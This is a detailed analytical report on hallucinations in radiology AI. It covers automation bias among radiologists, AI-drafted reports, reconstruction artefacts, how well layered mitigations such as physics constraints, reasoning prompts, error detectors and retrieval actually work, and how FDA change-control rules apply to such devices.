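Radiologists can record their own opinion before the software shows its result, but the radiograph study suggests that this gives only limited protection against the AI's errors. Participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and wrong feedback still lowered their performance by 4.8 points. The study had no comparison group that saw the same feedback from the start, so it is unclear whether the loss would otherwise have been larger.

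In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents graded mammograms, reassessed them with the AI's output, and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a grade, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's output gives residents an opinion to defend, but they can still become more confident in a wrong opinion if the AI agrees with it.

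A stricter arrangement keeps the two readings independent and sends disagreements to someone else. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced the second of two mammography readers with AI. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, this halved the number of independent human readings and preserved cancer detection, at about 1.02 times the rate of two radiologists. It also increased the number of cases that needed arbitration by 38%. The design prevents the AI from influencing the radiologist's first opinion, but arbitrators may still defer to the AI.

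If software marks a brain bleed before a trainee opens the scan, the trainee loses a chance to practise finding it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that this could leave future radiologists less able to notice when the software is wrong.

### Draft reports

A draft report takes more checking than a detector's mark, which points to one place. The draft may contain dozens of statements, and a reader will assume anything it doesn't mention is normal. The radiologist has to check every sentence against the image and then search the image for anything the draft left out, which is almost as much work as reading the scan without a draft.

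Radiologists already review AI drafts on a large scale. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* claims that by 22 October 2026 the company's vision-language models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations, an average of more than 37,000 a day, for radiologists to review under a research protocol. If radiologists missed one serious error per 1,000 drafts, about 37 serious errors would remain in each day's reports.

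Most research on AI-drafted reports doesn't examine how often radiologists miss errors in the drafts. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of AI-generated reports in radiology and related fields. In 66 of them, the system worked alone and people judged its output afterwards. Only 15 examined clinicians who worked with a draft. Huang and colleagues judged none of the studies to have a low risk of bias and rated 86 as having a high or serious risk.

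Hong and colleagues, whose study of chest radiographs is among the 101, collected 8,580 ratings each for AI reports and radiologists' reports. Readers accepted the AI reports in 70.5% of ratings and the radiologists' reports in 73.3%. They noted false findings in 11.3% and 9.7% of ratings respectively, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. Several readers rated the same reports, so there were fewer than 8,580 separate cases. Readers also rejected the radiologists' reports in more than a quarter of ratings, so a rejected draft does not necessarily contain a hallucination.

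Researchers have not established how often invented sentences, omissions or wrong-side errors in AI drafts survive into signed reports. To measure this, they would have to mark every error in the drafts and look for it again in the signed reports. Huang and colleagues found six studies with clinically interpretable safety results, but the studies defined and counted errors too differently to be pooled.

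The experiments with detectors at least suggest that omissions and wrong-side errors deserve the most concern. An invented finding gives the radiologist a place to check, whereas an omission gives none. Omissions also resemble the wrongly downgraded mammograms that misled experts as often as beginners. A real fracture reported on the wrong side is easy to overlook because the rest of the statement matches the image.

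### Do drafts save time?

Yesil (October 2026) claimed in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* that clinicians spend the time they save on correcting the software's mistakes. The article is based on the review by Huang and colleagues, but it conflates two unrelated studies. In the first, AI assistance cut the time to read brain MRI scans from 61 to 53 seconds. In the second, by Serapio and colleagues (2024), readers edited impressions, the short conclusions at the end of a report. They spent 18.29 seconds and changed 12.32 words when editing drafts from a language model, compared with 12.20 seconds and 5.74 words for the radiologist baseline.

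The extra six seconds in Serapio's study don't offset the eight seconds saved in the other, because different radiologists were doing different work. Serapio's comparison also seems to cover only the time spent editing existing impressions. If so, it leaves out the time a radiologist needs to write one, which a draft is supposed to save. The study shows that the model's impressions needed more correction than human ones, but not that a radiologist would have finished sooner without the model's drafts.

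The best evidence on total time comes from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) describes a study of 23,960 radiographs, half of them reported with AI drafts. Reports took a mean of 159.8 seconds with a draft, including any correction, and 189.2 seconds without, a saving of 15.5%. Individual savings can differ a lot from this average. In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology said his time fell from 75 seconds to about 45, a saving of 40%.

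A peer review of 800 of the Northwestern studies found no difference in accuracy or text quality between reports written with AI drafts and those written without them. That is reassuring, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate increase in errors. For example, if half of the 800 had drafts, and reviewers found serious problems in 20 of the 400 reports written without drafts and 30 of the 400 written with them, that 50% increase would not be statistically significant.

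Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* claims larger efficiency gains of 27% for CT and 31% for X-rays. The company also had panels of radiologists compare AI drafts with earlier reports that radiologists had written without AI. Serious errors were about as common in the drafts as in the earlier reports, or less common. Because this test compared the software with radiologists, it does not measure how well radiologists correct the software's errors.

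### The First Read evaluation

Aidoc's First Read is an investigational system that drafts whole reports from CT scans and chest radiographs. Aidoc (2026) listed automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting when it announced the system's FDA "breakthrough" status in June 2026. In late November, the company released results from more than 20,000 cases. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent subspecialist radiologists rated finished reports without knowing which had started from a draft.

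| Share of reports | CT, with First Read | CT, without | Chest X-ray, with First Read | Chest X-ray, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed | 97.0% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The company's headline reductions of 45% and 31% amount to 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports, which would be a substantial benefit. But the figures come from the developer, which calls the study preliminary, and the comparison is fair only if the scans in the two groups were equally difficult. A full paper would need to report who paid for the study, which hospitals took part and why some scans had a draft and others did not.

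The results also do not separate the errors that First Read helped to prevent from those it introduced. Suppose that drafts prevented 30 discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports but caused 10 new ones because radiologists accepted false statements. The net reduction would be 20 per 1,000, the figure Aidoc reports. The number of new errors would be more useful than the net figure to a hospital that wants to train its staff to catch the software's errors.

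### The blind spot for reconstruction errors

In all of these studies, a careful reader could in principle find the error by looking at the image. This doesn't work when reconstruction software has added a false structure to the image or erased a real one. The radiologist then has nothing independent to check the image against, and knowledge of normal anatomy is of limited use because the network has learned to produce anatomy that looks normal.

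A conventional reconstruction of the same measurements is probably the easiest comparison to provide for the AI image. It will look worse, but it contains no anatomy learned from other patients. If a lesion is visible in the conventional image and missing from the AI image, something has gone wrong. The comparison fails when the conventional image lacks the lesion too, as with the simulated brain lesion at 8-fold acceleration, although the poor quality of that image would at least be a warning. Radiologists would also have to look at a second set of images for every patient.

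If the hospital has kept the raw measurements, it can also check the image for data consistency or apply Iagaru and colleagues' replacement test to a suspicious structure. Neither check can confirm a structure that lies in the null space. Few radiologists could run either check themselves, so software or a physicist would have to do it.

Earlier scans are easier to use. A cyst that also appears on last year's scan is unlikely to be a hallucination, unless the same software reconstructed both scans. A new structure is harder to judge because it may be the new disease the radiologist is looking for. If a known metastasis has disappeared, the treatment may have worked or the network may have removed it from the image.

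A repeat scan can settle whether a finding is real only if it measures something different from the first scan. The toy scanner from earlier measures only x1 + x2 and x3, so a second scan of the same patient gives (4, 5) again, and a network that turned this into (4, 0, 5) will do so again. The false contrast then appears on both scans and looks confirmed. Measuring x1 alone would reveal the error.

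When noise is the problem, repeating the measurement helps, but slowly. In the noisy version of the example, the third reading was 0 for the true image and 0.04 for the false one, with noise of about 0.05. Averaging n readings divides the noise by √n, so it takes 25 readings to reduce the noise to 0.01 and make the difference clear. On a real scanner, it would be better to record more of k-space, or to use a higher radiation dose in CT. Either option sacrifices some of the speed or safety that was the reason for using AI, so it makes sense mainly when a doubtful structure would change the patient's treatment.

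All of these checks can reveal an invented structure if the radiologist suspects it. An erased lesion arouses no suspicion, so someone has to check for erasures routinely. A hospital could run the kind of lesion test proposed for developers on complete scans from its own patients, but it would need a fairly large sample. If the software preserved all 300 lesions in a test, the true erasure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

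## When does combining the mitigations help?

Physics-based constraints, chain-of-thought prompting and radiologist review act at different stages, so combining them seems natural. In their June 2026 review, Alshahrani and Behzad conclude that the mitigations address different failure modes and are effective when combined. Whether the combination is effective depends on how many errors still reach the patient, which only an experiment can measure.

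### What the June 2026 review did

Alshahrani and Behzad call their method a structured narrative. They searched medical and computing databases, screened the studies against set criteria, added FDA regulatory documents, and described the findings by theme. They did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured different things. This kind of review can show that a mitigation has worked somewhere, but it can show what several mitigations do together only if one of its sources tested the combination.

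The review reports no experiment that combines the three mitigations. It supports physics-based constraints with the gain of about 1 dB, prompting with the 86.4% of comparisons, and human review with figures that include the 99.1% of rejected flags. These figures have no common unit, so they can't be added. The review's plans for future work include prospective tests of retrieval and reasoning, but no test of the combination.

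The review also recommends layers of error detection. One of them, sFRC, would not work as described, because it needs a complete scan for comparison and the review presents it as suited to scans for which no true image exists.

### Which remedy reaches which error

The table lists the remedies against the five failure modes. "Tested" means an experiment has measured the remedy's effect on that kind of error or a close proxy, whether or not it helped. "Inferred" means the remedy could work in principle but has not been tested directly.

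| Failure mode | Physics-based constraint | Chain-of-thought prompting | Radiologist review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure invented or erased in an image | Tested, mostly with image scores; can't settle the null space | Out of reach | Inferred; needs a comparison image |
| 2. Detector's false or missed finding | Out of reach | Out of reach | Tested; catches many errors but not all |
| 3. Report statement without support in the image | Out of reach | Tested; usually lowered accuracy | Inferred; nobody has counted the errors that survive |
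| 4. Wrong inference from correct findings | Out of reach | Tested; helped on text questions | Tested on diagnostic advice |
| 5. Invented side, measurement or earlier scan | Out of reach | Inferred | Tested for a detector's measurements, inferred for drafts |

Constraints and prompting target different errors, so their benefits should add up. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 40 are false structures in images and 60 are wrong inferences in text. A constraint that removes half of the false structures leaves 80 errors, and so does a prompt that removes a third of the wrong inferences. Using both leaves 60. The combination might do slightly better, because a report can't describe a false lesion that the constraint has kept out of the image.

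This calculation assumes that each remedy reduces errors on its own. If most of the text errors come from misread images, chain-of-thought prompting may add errors, and combining it with the physics-based constraint could do worse than the constraint alone. Radiologist review covers the same kinds of errors as the other two remedies, so the benefit of adding it depends on which errors they leave behind.

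### The arithmetic of combined layers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer working without a filter would catch 80 of 100 errors (the "catchable" errors) and miss 20. A filter, meaning any mitigation that acts before the review, removes 50 of the 100.

| Arrangement | Catchable errors left | Uncatchable errors left | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 20 | 20 |
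| Filter removes half of every kind | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter removes 48 catchable and 2 uncatchable errors | 32 | 18 | 18 |
| Same filter, but the reviewer misses a fifth of the catchable errors left | 32 | 18 | 24.4 |

Both filters remove half of the errors, but one halves the number that get through and the other lowers it by only a tenth. In the last row, the reviewer relies on the filter and checks less carefully, which lets through more errors than if there were no filter at all. If C is the number of catchable errors left, U the number of uncatchable ones, and m the share of catchable errors that a less careful reviewer misses, then

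errors that get through = U + mC

The filter does harm when this exceeds 20. For the uneven filter, it is 18 + 32m, which exceeds 20 when the reviewer misses more than 6.25% of the catchable errors (m). For the even filter, it is 10 + 40m, which exceeds 20 when m is above 25%.

A filter therefore helps most if it removes errors that the reviewer can't catch. Where both can catch the same kinds of error, the errors that the filter misses should be little or no more likely than others to escape the reviewer. The uneven filter fails this test because the reviewer would miss 36% of the errors it leaves (18 of 50), compared with 20% of all errors. The reviewer must also stay as vigilant as before the filter was introduced. The illustration also assumes that the filter adds no errors, which isn't always true of chain-of-thought prompting.

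AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. The readers therefore missed roughly 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found, which is far above either threshold. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cases less. The comparison is loose because these readers saw an explicit wrong suggestion, while a radiologist may not know that a filter has run. But the result shows that automation bias can be strong enough to cancel the benefit of a good filter.

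### Reasoning shown to radiologists

Chain-of-thought prompting can also help the reviewer directly if the software displays the model's steps. The radiologist can then check the steps for any that are false, instead of only agreeing or disagreeing with a conclusion such as "pulmonary embolism".

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, and each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They did not correct GPT-4's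 errors. The last column of the table covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

| Output shown | GPT-4 alone, correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

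Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct its errors. The figures support this when the reasoning group is compared with the group shown a list of diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the group shown only a diagnosis, because radiologists in those two groups gave GPT-4's wrong answer about equally often. The reasoning group's wrong-answer rate also comes from only four cases. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, 94.0% of the radiologists' answers still matched its diagnosis. The radiologists may have reached some of those diagnoses independently, but there is little sign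 that they treated the false steps as a warning.

Part of the gain came from better advice. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning group still did better after adjustment for whether GPT-4's output was correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally correct in all three formats. They point out that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most.

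The study comes close to varying reasoning and review independently, because it also scored GPT-4's answers without a radiologist. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4's own accuracy by 5 points and the accuracy of the radiologists who used it by 7.2 points. Given the uncertainty, the difference between these gains is far too small to show that reasoning and review strengthen each other.

Adding a radiologist also did not improve on the model alone. GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning, so a radiologist who accepted every step-by-step answer would have scored higher. This shows that a reviewer can reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, but it does not justify dropping review in hospitals. Radiologists there have the whole examination and the patient's history, while this quiz gave them one or two images. The study also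 measured diagnostic accuracy and did not count hallucinations.

A later study by Song and colleagues with 10 readers, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, points to the same risk. Better written rationales made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but may also have made them rely too much on wrong suggestions. Song and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but false rationales. Trainees are therefore probably the readers who most need explanations and are most easily misled by them.

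An AI can also explain its answer with images. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which the AI either put a box around the suspicious area or showed similar images from earlier patients. The box shows the person reading the X-ray where to check. The similar images show what the disease looks like in other people, but they don't establish that this patient has it.

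It may also matter when the radiologist sees the model's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming their own hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. However, radiologists who first read the image independently are less likely to miss the same findings as the model, so a hospital has to choose between the two benefits.

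### Software that tells the reader where to look

Checking everything takes time, and senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Report-error detectors, which are usually language models, highlight doubtful passages for a second look. In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, Peng, whose team tested three such models, compares them to a smart proofreader sitting beside the radiologist.

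Because serious errors are rare in ordinary reports, most highlighted passages may be correct. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested a way to reduce these false alarms on 1,000 reports of X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. A language model first extracts the relevant content of the report, then looks for errors, and finally rechecks each suspected error and discards false alarms. Compared with a single prompt, this more than doubled the share of flags that identified real errors. It also reduced the number of reports a person had to review from 192 to 88 and the cost from $9.72 to $5.58, with no reported loss in the ability to detect errors. This is good evidence that a second automatic check can reduce the reviewer's work, but it doesn't show how many errors remain after the review.

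The benefit also depends on the kind of error. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists checked a detector's results on 50 real reports for each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Confirmed by both radiologists | Confirmed by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription mistake | 42 (84%) | 48 (96%) |
| Left and right confused | 30 (60%) | 38 (76%) |
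| Interval change (altered information or details) | 15 (30%) | 46 (92%) |
| Negation (a "no" missing or misplaced) | 12 (24%) | 31 (62%) |

The two radiologists disagreed on 31 of the 50 interval-change cases, so a combined system's results would depend heavily on who did the reviewing. The detector did best on transcription mistakes, which people can often spot easily too.

Other results vary widely. *RadCLARE*, a detector trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports, found 437 of 506 errors in 1,000 reports, and 88.3% of its flags were correct. But the test set had about one error for every two reports, and a high share of correct flags is much easier to achieve when errors are that common. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about these two general-purpose models, which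 received no examples of the task. A hospital therefore can't assume that every capable language model will work as a second check.

Knowing how well the detector and the radiologist each perform is also not enough. In a test by Gertz and colleagues, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and senior radiologists found 89.3%. If their misses were independent, the share that both missed would be

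0.173 × 0.107 ≈ 1.9%

If GPT-4 missed every error the radiologists missed, adding it would not help, and 10.7% would still get through. To find out where a real pair falls between these extremes, researchers would have to report how many errors both missed and check whether radiologists read less carefully when they know software will check the report.

A detector that reads only text can find contradictions, such as fluid around the right lung in one sentence and the left lung in another, but it would miss fluid that isn't there if the whole report describes it consistently. Software that also examines the image could catch this error. In a study by Kathait and colleagues, cited in the same review, a system that checked 898 reports for confusion of left and right was 97.4% accurate from the text alone and 98.3% accurate when it could also query the image, a difference of about eight reports.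 The benefit might be larger for invented findings, but the checking model could also misread the image in the same way as the model that drafted the report.

Written reasoning can use up much of the time an error detector saves. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Grok3 took about 12 seconds per report. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took 92 seconds, while the fastest radiologist took 109.

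Some software directs the radiologist to the image instead of the text. *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human* (2025) describes CoRaX, which points to abnormalities that a radiologist may have overlooked on a chest radiograph. In one dataset, it corrected 115 of 332 of these oversights (34.6%). It identified the correct region 58.0% of the time, so a radiologist who looked only where it pointed would often look in the wrong place.

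An uncertainty map could do something similar for reconstruction errors. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, makes such a map by running the network many times on the same scan, randomly switching off different parts each time, and marking the pixels where the results vary. Alshahrani and Behzad recommend this type of method because it needs no true image for comparison, but they give no data on whether radiologists catch more errors with it.

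Such a map can also share the image's error. If the network has learned to assign all of the toy scanner's x1 + x2 to the first pixel, every run will return roughly (4, 0, 5) and the map will show almost no uncertainty, even though (2, 2, 5) fits the measurements equally well. A radiologist relying on the map would then have less reason to check the false contrast.

### Retrieval combined with reasoning

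Researchers have tested reasoning more often with retrieval than with physics-based constraints. Retrieval supplies medical facts that a model lacks, so it mainly addresses mode 4. Salehi and colleagues describe a study by Wada and colleagues that tested retrieval on a narrow task, answering questions about contrast material, the dye that makes structures stand out on scans. Retrieval reduced hallucinated answers from 8% to 0%. The reported test statistic fits 100 answers in each group, and with a sample that size, the true rate with retrieval could still be as high as about 3%.

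Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, combined retrieval with reasoning on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions, all in text. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the main diagnostic concepts from the question.
2. A supervising program assigns each answer option to a separate research module.
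3. The modules search Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and refine their searches if necessary.
4. A language model writes a report with the evidence for and against each option.
5. The model under test reads the report and chooses an answer.

Across 25 models, average accuracy was 67% without help, 69% with a single round of retrieval, and 75% with the full system. On a separate set of 65 exam questions, the full system raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. The combination did better than simple retrieval, but the study had no condition with the extra reasoning and no retrieval, so the two contributions can't be separated. GPT-4o-mini also helped write the evidence reports, so the smallest models may have gained partly because a more capable model had done some of the work.

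The benefit depended on whether the search found the right material. A radiologist judged the retrieved text fully relevant for 48 of the 104 questions. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on those questions, while the overall averages imply a gain of only about 3 points on the other 56.

Wind and colleagues also report a hallucination rate of 9.4%, counting a hallucination as a wrong answer given despite relevant text. But they divide by all 104 questions, including 56 that could not count as hallucinations under this definition. Among the other 48, the rate is about 19%. They had no comparable rate for the models without retrieval, so they showed only that the system reduced wrong answers, not hallucinations specifically.

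Some models did worse with the combination. DeepSeek-R1 answered 85 questions correctly without help, 82 with simple retrieval and 83 with the full system. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, answered 48 correctly with simple retrieval but only 43 with the full system, perhaps because it could not use a long report. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The average for the six largest models rose from 80.4% to 83.5%, which was not statistically significant either. A model with strong knowledge and reasoning has less to gain from the full system, which took an average of 324 seconds per question instead of 54.

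Retrieval can also help the radiologist. The radiologist in the study answered 51% of the questions correctly without help and 68% with the same reports that the models received. The gain is large, but it comes from one person who answered the same questions twice.

Wu, Ai and Wu (2026), in *HalluciGuard-eye*, combined retrieval from a graph of eye diseases with a check that compares the text with the image. They report 42.2% fewer hallucinations than with leading medical models. When they removed the retrieval, their factuality score fell by 9.4 points on EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs, which shows that retrieval contributed something the rest of the system did not. But the researchers designed the score themselves, and textbook facts about a disease can't establish whether a patient's photograph shows it.

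### What the systematic review found

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, 11 of them in radiology or medical imaging. It concludes that combined approaches generally did better than single ones. Its categories include retrieval, self-checking, special training and human review, but not physics-based constraints, so it can't support a claim about all three mitigations discussed here.

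In a study by Varshney and colleagues, retrieval combined with checks on low-confidence statements reduced hallucinations by 40–60% compared with standard approaches. For retrieval alone, Basu and Huynh give a range of 30–50%. The ranges overlap and come from different studies, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the extra checks added. *Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Environments*, a review by Huang, puts the typical improvement from retrieval at only 15–25%. A hospital would need to compare the remedies on the same questions, with the same model and the same definition of an error.

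The figure for human review is even less certain. Basu and Huynh's table gives 85–95% as the reduction in hallucinations, and their abstract mentions reductions of up to 95%. But the text gives 85–95% as the accuracy of systems with human review, which is a different quantity. If a system is wrong in 20% of cases and review raises its accuracy to 90%, errors fall by only half. The table also gives 20–40% as the reduction in hallucinations from red teaming, in which experts deliberately provoke errors, but the abstract describes this figure as an improvement in detecting hallucinations.

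Basu and Huynh did not pool the results because the studies differed too much, and they rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. They acknowledge that few studies have systematically compared combinations. Their evidence makes it plausible that retrieval and checking work better together on text, but it can't show which combination is best or how large the benefit would be in a radiology department.

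Huang proposes matching the checks to the risk. Well-supported answers would pass with little delay, borderline ones would get more retrieval and automatic checks, and high-risk ones, such as cancer recommendations, would always go to a clinician, regardless of the model's confidence. This could help reviewers stay vigilant by giving them fewer, more important cases. However, errors in cases classed as low risk would get no human review, so the approach depends on how well the software estimates risk.

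### How to test all three together

No trial appears to vary all three remedies independently. The experiments with radiologists and the studies of retrieval left out physics-based constraints, and the studies of constraints did not measure errors in reports. A factorial trial could connect these lines of research by testing all eight combinations of the three remedies, with each either present or absent.

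Researchers could start from complete MRI scans with marked lesions and discard most of the k-space data to imitate fast scans. They would reconstruct each scan with and without a physics-based constraint, then have a vision-language model draft reports with and without written reasoning. Radiologists would review half of the drafts. The researchers would compare every report with the complete scan and count the errors in each failure mode. No radiologist should see the same patient twice, because remembering the first version would affect the second reading.

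To tell whether two remedies work independently, the researchers would compare the errors left by both with

errors with remedy A × errors with remedy B / errors with neither

In the illustration above, the filter alone leaves 50 of 100 errors and the reviewer alone leaves 20, so if the two worked independently, 50 × 20 / 100 = 10 errors would remain after both. With the even filter, 10 do remain, but with the uneven filter, 18 remain. Comparing the combination only with no mitigation would hide this problem, because a drop from 100 errors to 18 looks like a success.

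Such a trial might have to be large. Researchers would need about 200 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of errors that survive, and about 6,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 18%. They could plant errors in the drafts to reach these numbers, but radiologists who keep finding errors may become more careful than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

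## What do medical-device rules require of these mitigations?

A trial tests one fixed version of each remedy, but products change after they reach hospitals. Changing the design or weights of a reconstruction network after release usually means training and testing it again, whereas developers can edit a prompt in minutes. Radiologist review can change without any action by the developer, for example if a hospital gives each radiologist more scans to read. US device law mostly governs the manufacturer, so it controls changes to the software more directly than changes to the review.

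### When a change needs a new submission

A new device can reach the US market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

Federal regulations require a new submission for a 510(k)-cleared device when a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or when its intended use changes in a major way. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which generally needs a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

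These rules are poorly suited to software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA review future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

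The FDA's advice on writing such a plan is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

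The FDA issued this guidance in final form in December 2024 and issued the current version, also final and with the same title, in 2025. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, a manufacturer that uses it must follow it. A device changed in breach of its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek its seizure or an injunction.

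Section 515C also limits the use of a device with unreviewed changes as a predicate. If a competitor names such a device as its predicate, the FDA compares the competitor's product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The second FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what a manufacturer should submit about an AI device and how it should manage risk over the product's life. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025. In July 2026 the agency's website still marked it "Not for implementation", and no final version seems to have appeared since. The FDA's device centre had put finishing it on the B-list of *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, below its top priorities for the year.

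Alshahrani and Behzad infer from the two documents that managing hallucinations is a "lifecycle obligation". The FDA may be moving in that direction, but one document is a draft and the other only makes recommendations about an optional plan, so neither can create a legal duty. Legal duties come from the statute and the regulations, which also require manufacturers to run a quality system and document changes too small to need a submission.

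### When a changed prompt needs a new submission

This example is hypothetical because MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In the example, the FDA has cleared a device through a 510(k) to draft chest radiograph reports, which a radiologist checks and signs. The manufacturer has no change control plan and wants to edit the prompt. The table applies the general rule to three possible edits. The answers are inferences from that rule, not FDA decisions.

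| Edit to the prompt | Possible effect | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the report's headings in a different order | None, if tests show that the findings stay the same | Probably not |
| Have the model write reasoning steps before its findings | More or fewer false and missed findings | Probably |
| Have the model issue normal reports without a radiologist | A different intended use | Almost certainly |

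Short prompt edits can have large effects, so the manufacturer has to compare drafts from the old and new prompts even when an edit looks cosmetic. In the experiment with planted false details, a short change to the prompt more than halved GPT-4o's hallucination rate, and another equally short change could raise it.

A change control plan could avoid a new submission for the second edit. Suppose the authorised plan allows prompt changes meant to reduce invented findings. Under its protocol, the manufacturer tests each new prompt on 1,000 radiographs and can release it only if neither invented findings nor missed serious findings increase. A new prompt cuts invented findings from 40 to 25 but raises missed serious findings from 20 to 30. Total errors fall from 60 to 55, but the prompt fails because missed serious findings increased. The manufacturer can revise the prompt and test it again,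 or submit a new 510(k) to justify the trade-off.

Repeated testing creates a problem of its own, because prompts are so cheap to change. If a manufacturer tries 20 prompts that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

assuming the results are independent. The FDA's 2024 guidance separates tuning data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, from test data, which they use to measure the chosen version. It recommends that test data be independent and generally come from different hospitals. By the same logic, radiographs that helped the manufacturer choose a prompt are tuning data, and the final test needs new ones.

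A device can also change while its prompt stays the same, because many generative products run on another company's foundation model, which that company may update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, whoever made the model. The agency has asked what contracts or technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. A manufacturer could, for example, insist on keeping one version of the model until it has tested the next.

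The FDA has also suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, for device makers to refer to with the supplier's permission. That would help with the complaint that device makers know little about how the underlying model was built. But a supplier's file can't show how the model behaves with a particular prompt on chest radiographs.

Software updates can also affect how radiologists check the drafts. The 2024 guidance recommends that labelling mention the change control plan and be updated as changes take effect to describe them and the device's current performance. Radiologists need this information, but news of an improvement may make them readier to accept the drafts, as more accurate AI did in the study by Lee and colleagues. Testing only the drafts would miss this effect, so the plan for a report-drafting device should arguably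 include a test with radiologists.

### How radiologist review enters the safety case

A device's intended use is the purpose for which the manufacturer sells it. The same software could be described as "drafts chest radiograph reports for review and signature by a radiologist" or "reports chest radiographs", but the first description makes the radiologist responsible for catching the software's errors. The manufacturer can then argue that a certain number of false sentences in the drafts is acceptable because few will reach a signed report, but this argument fails if radiologists don't catch them.

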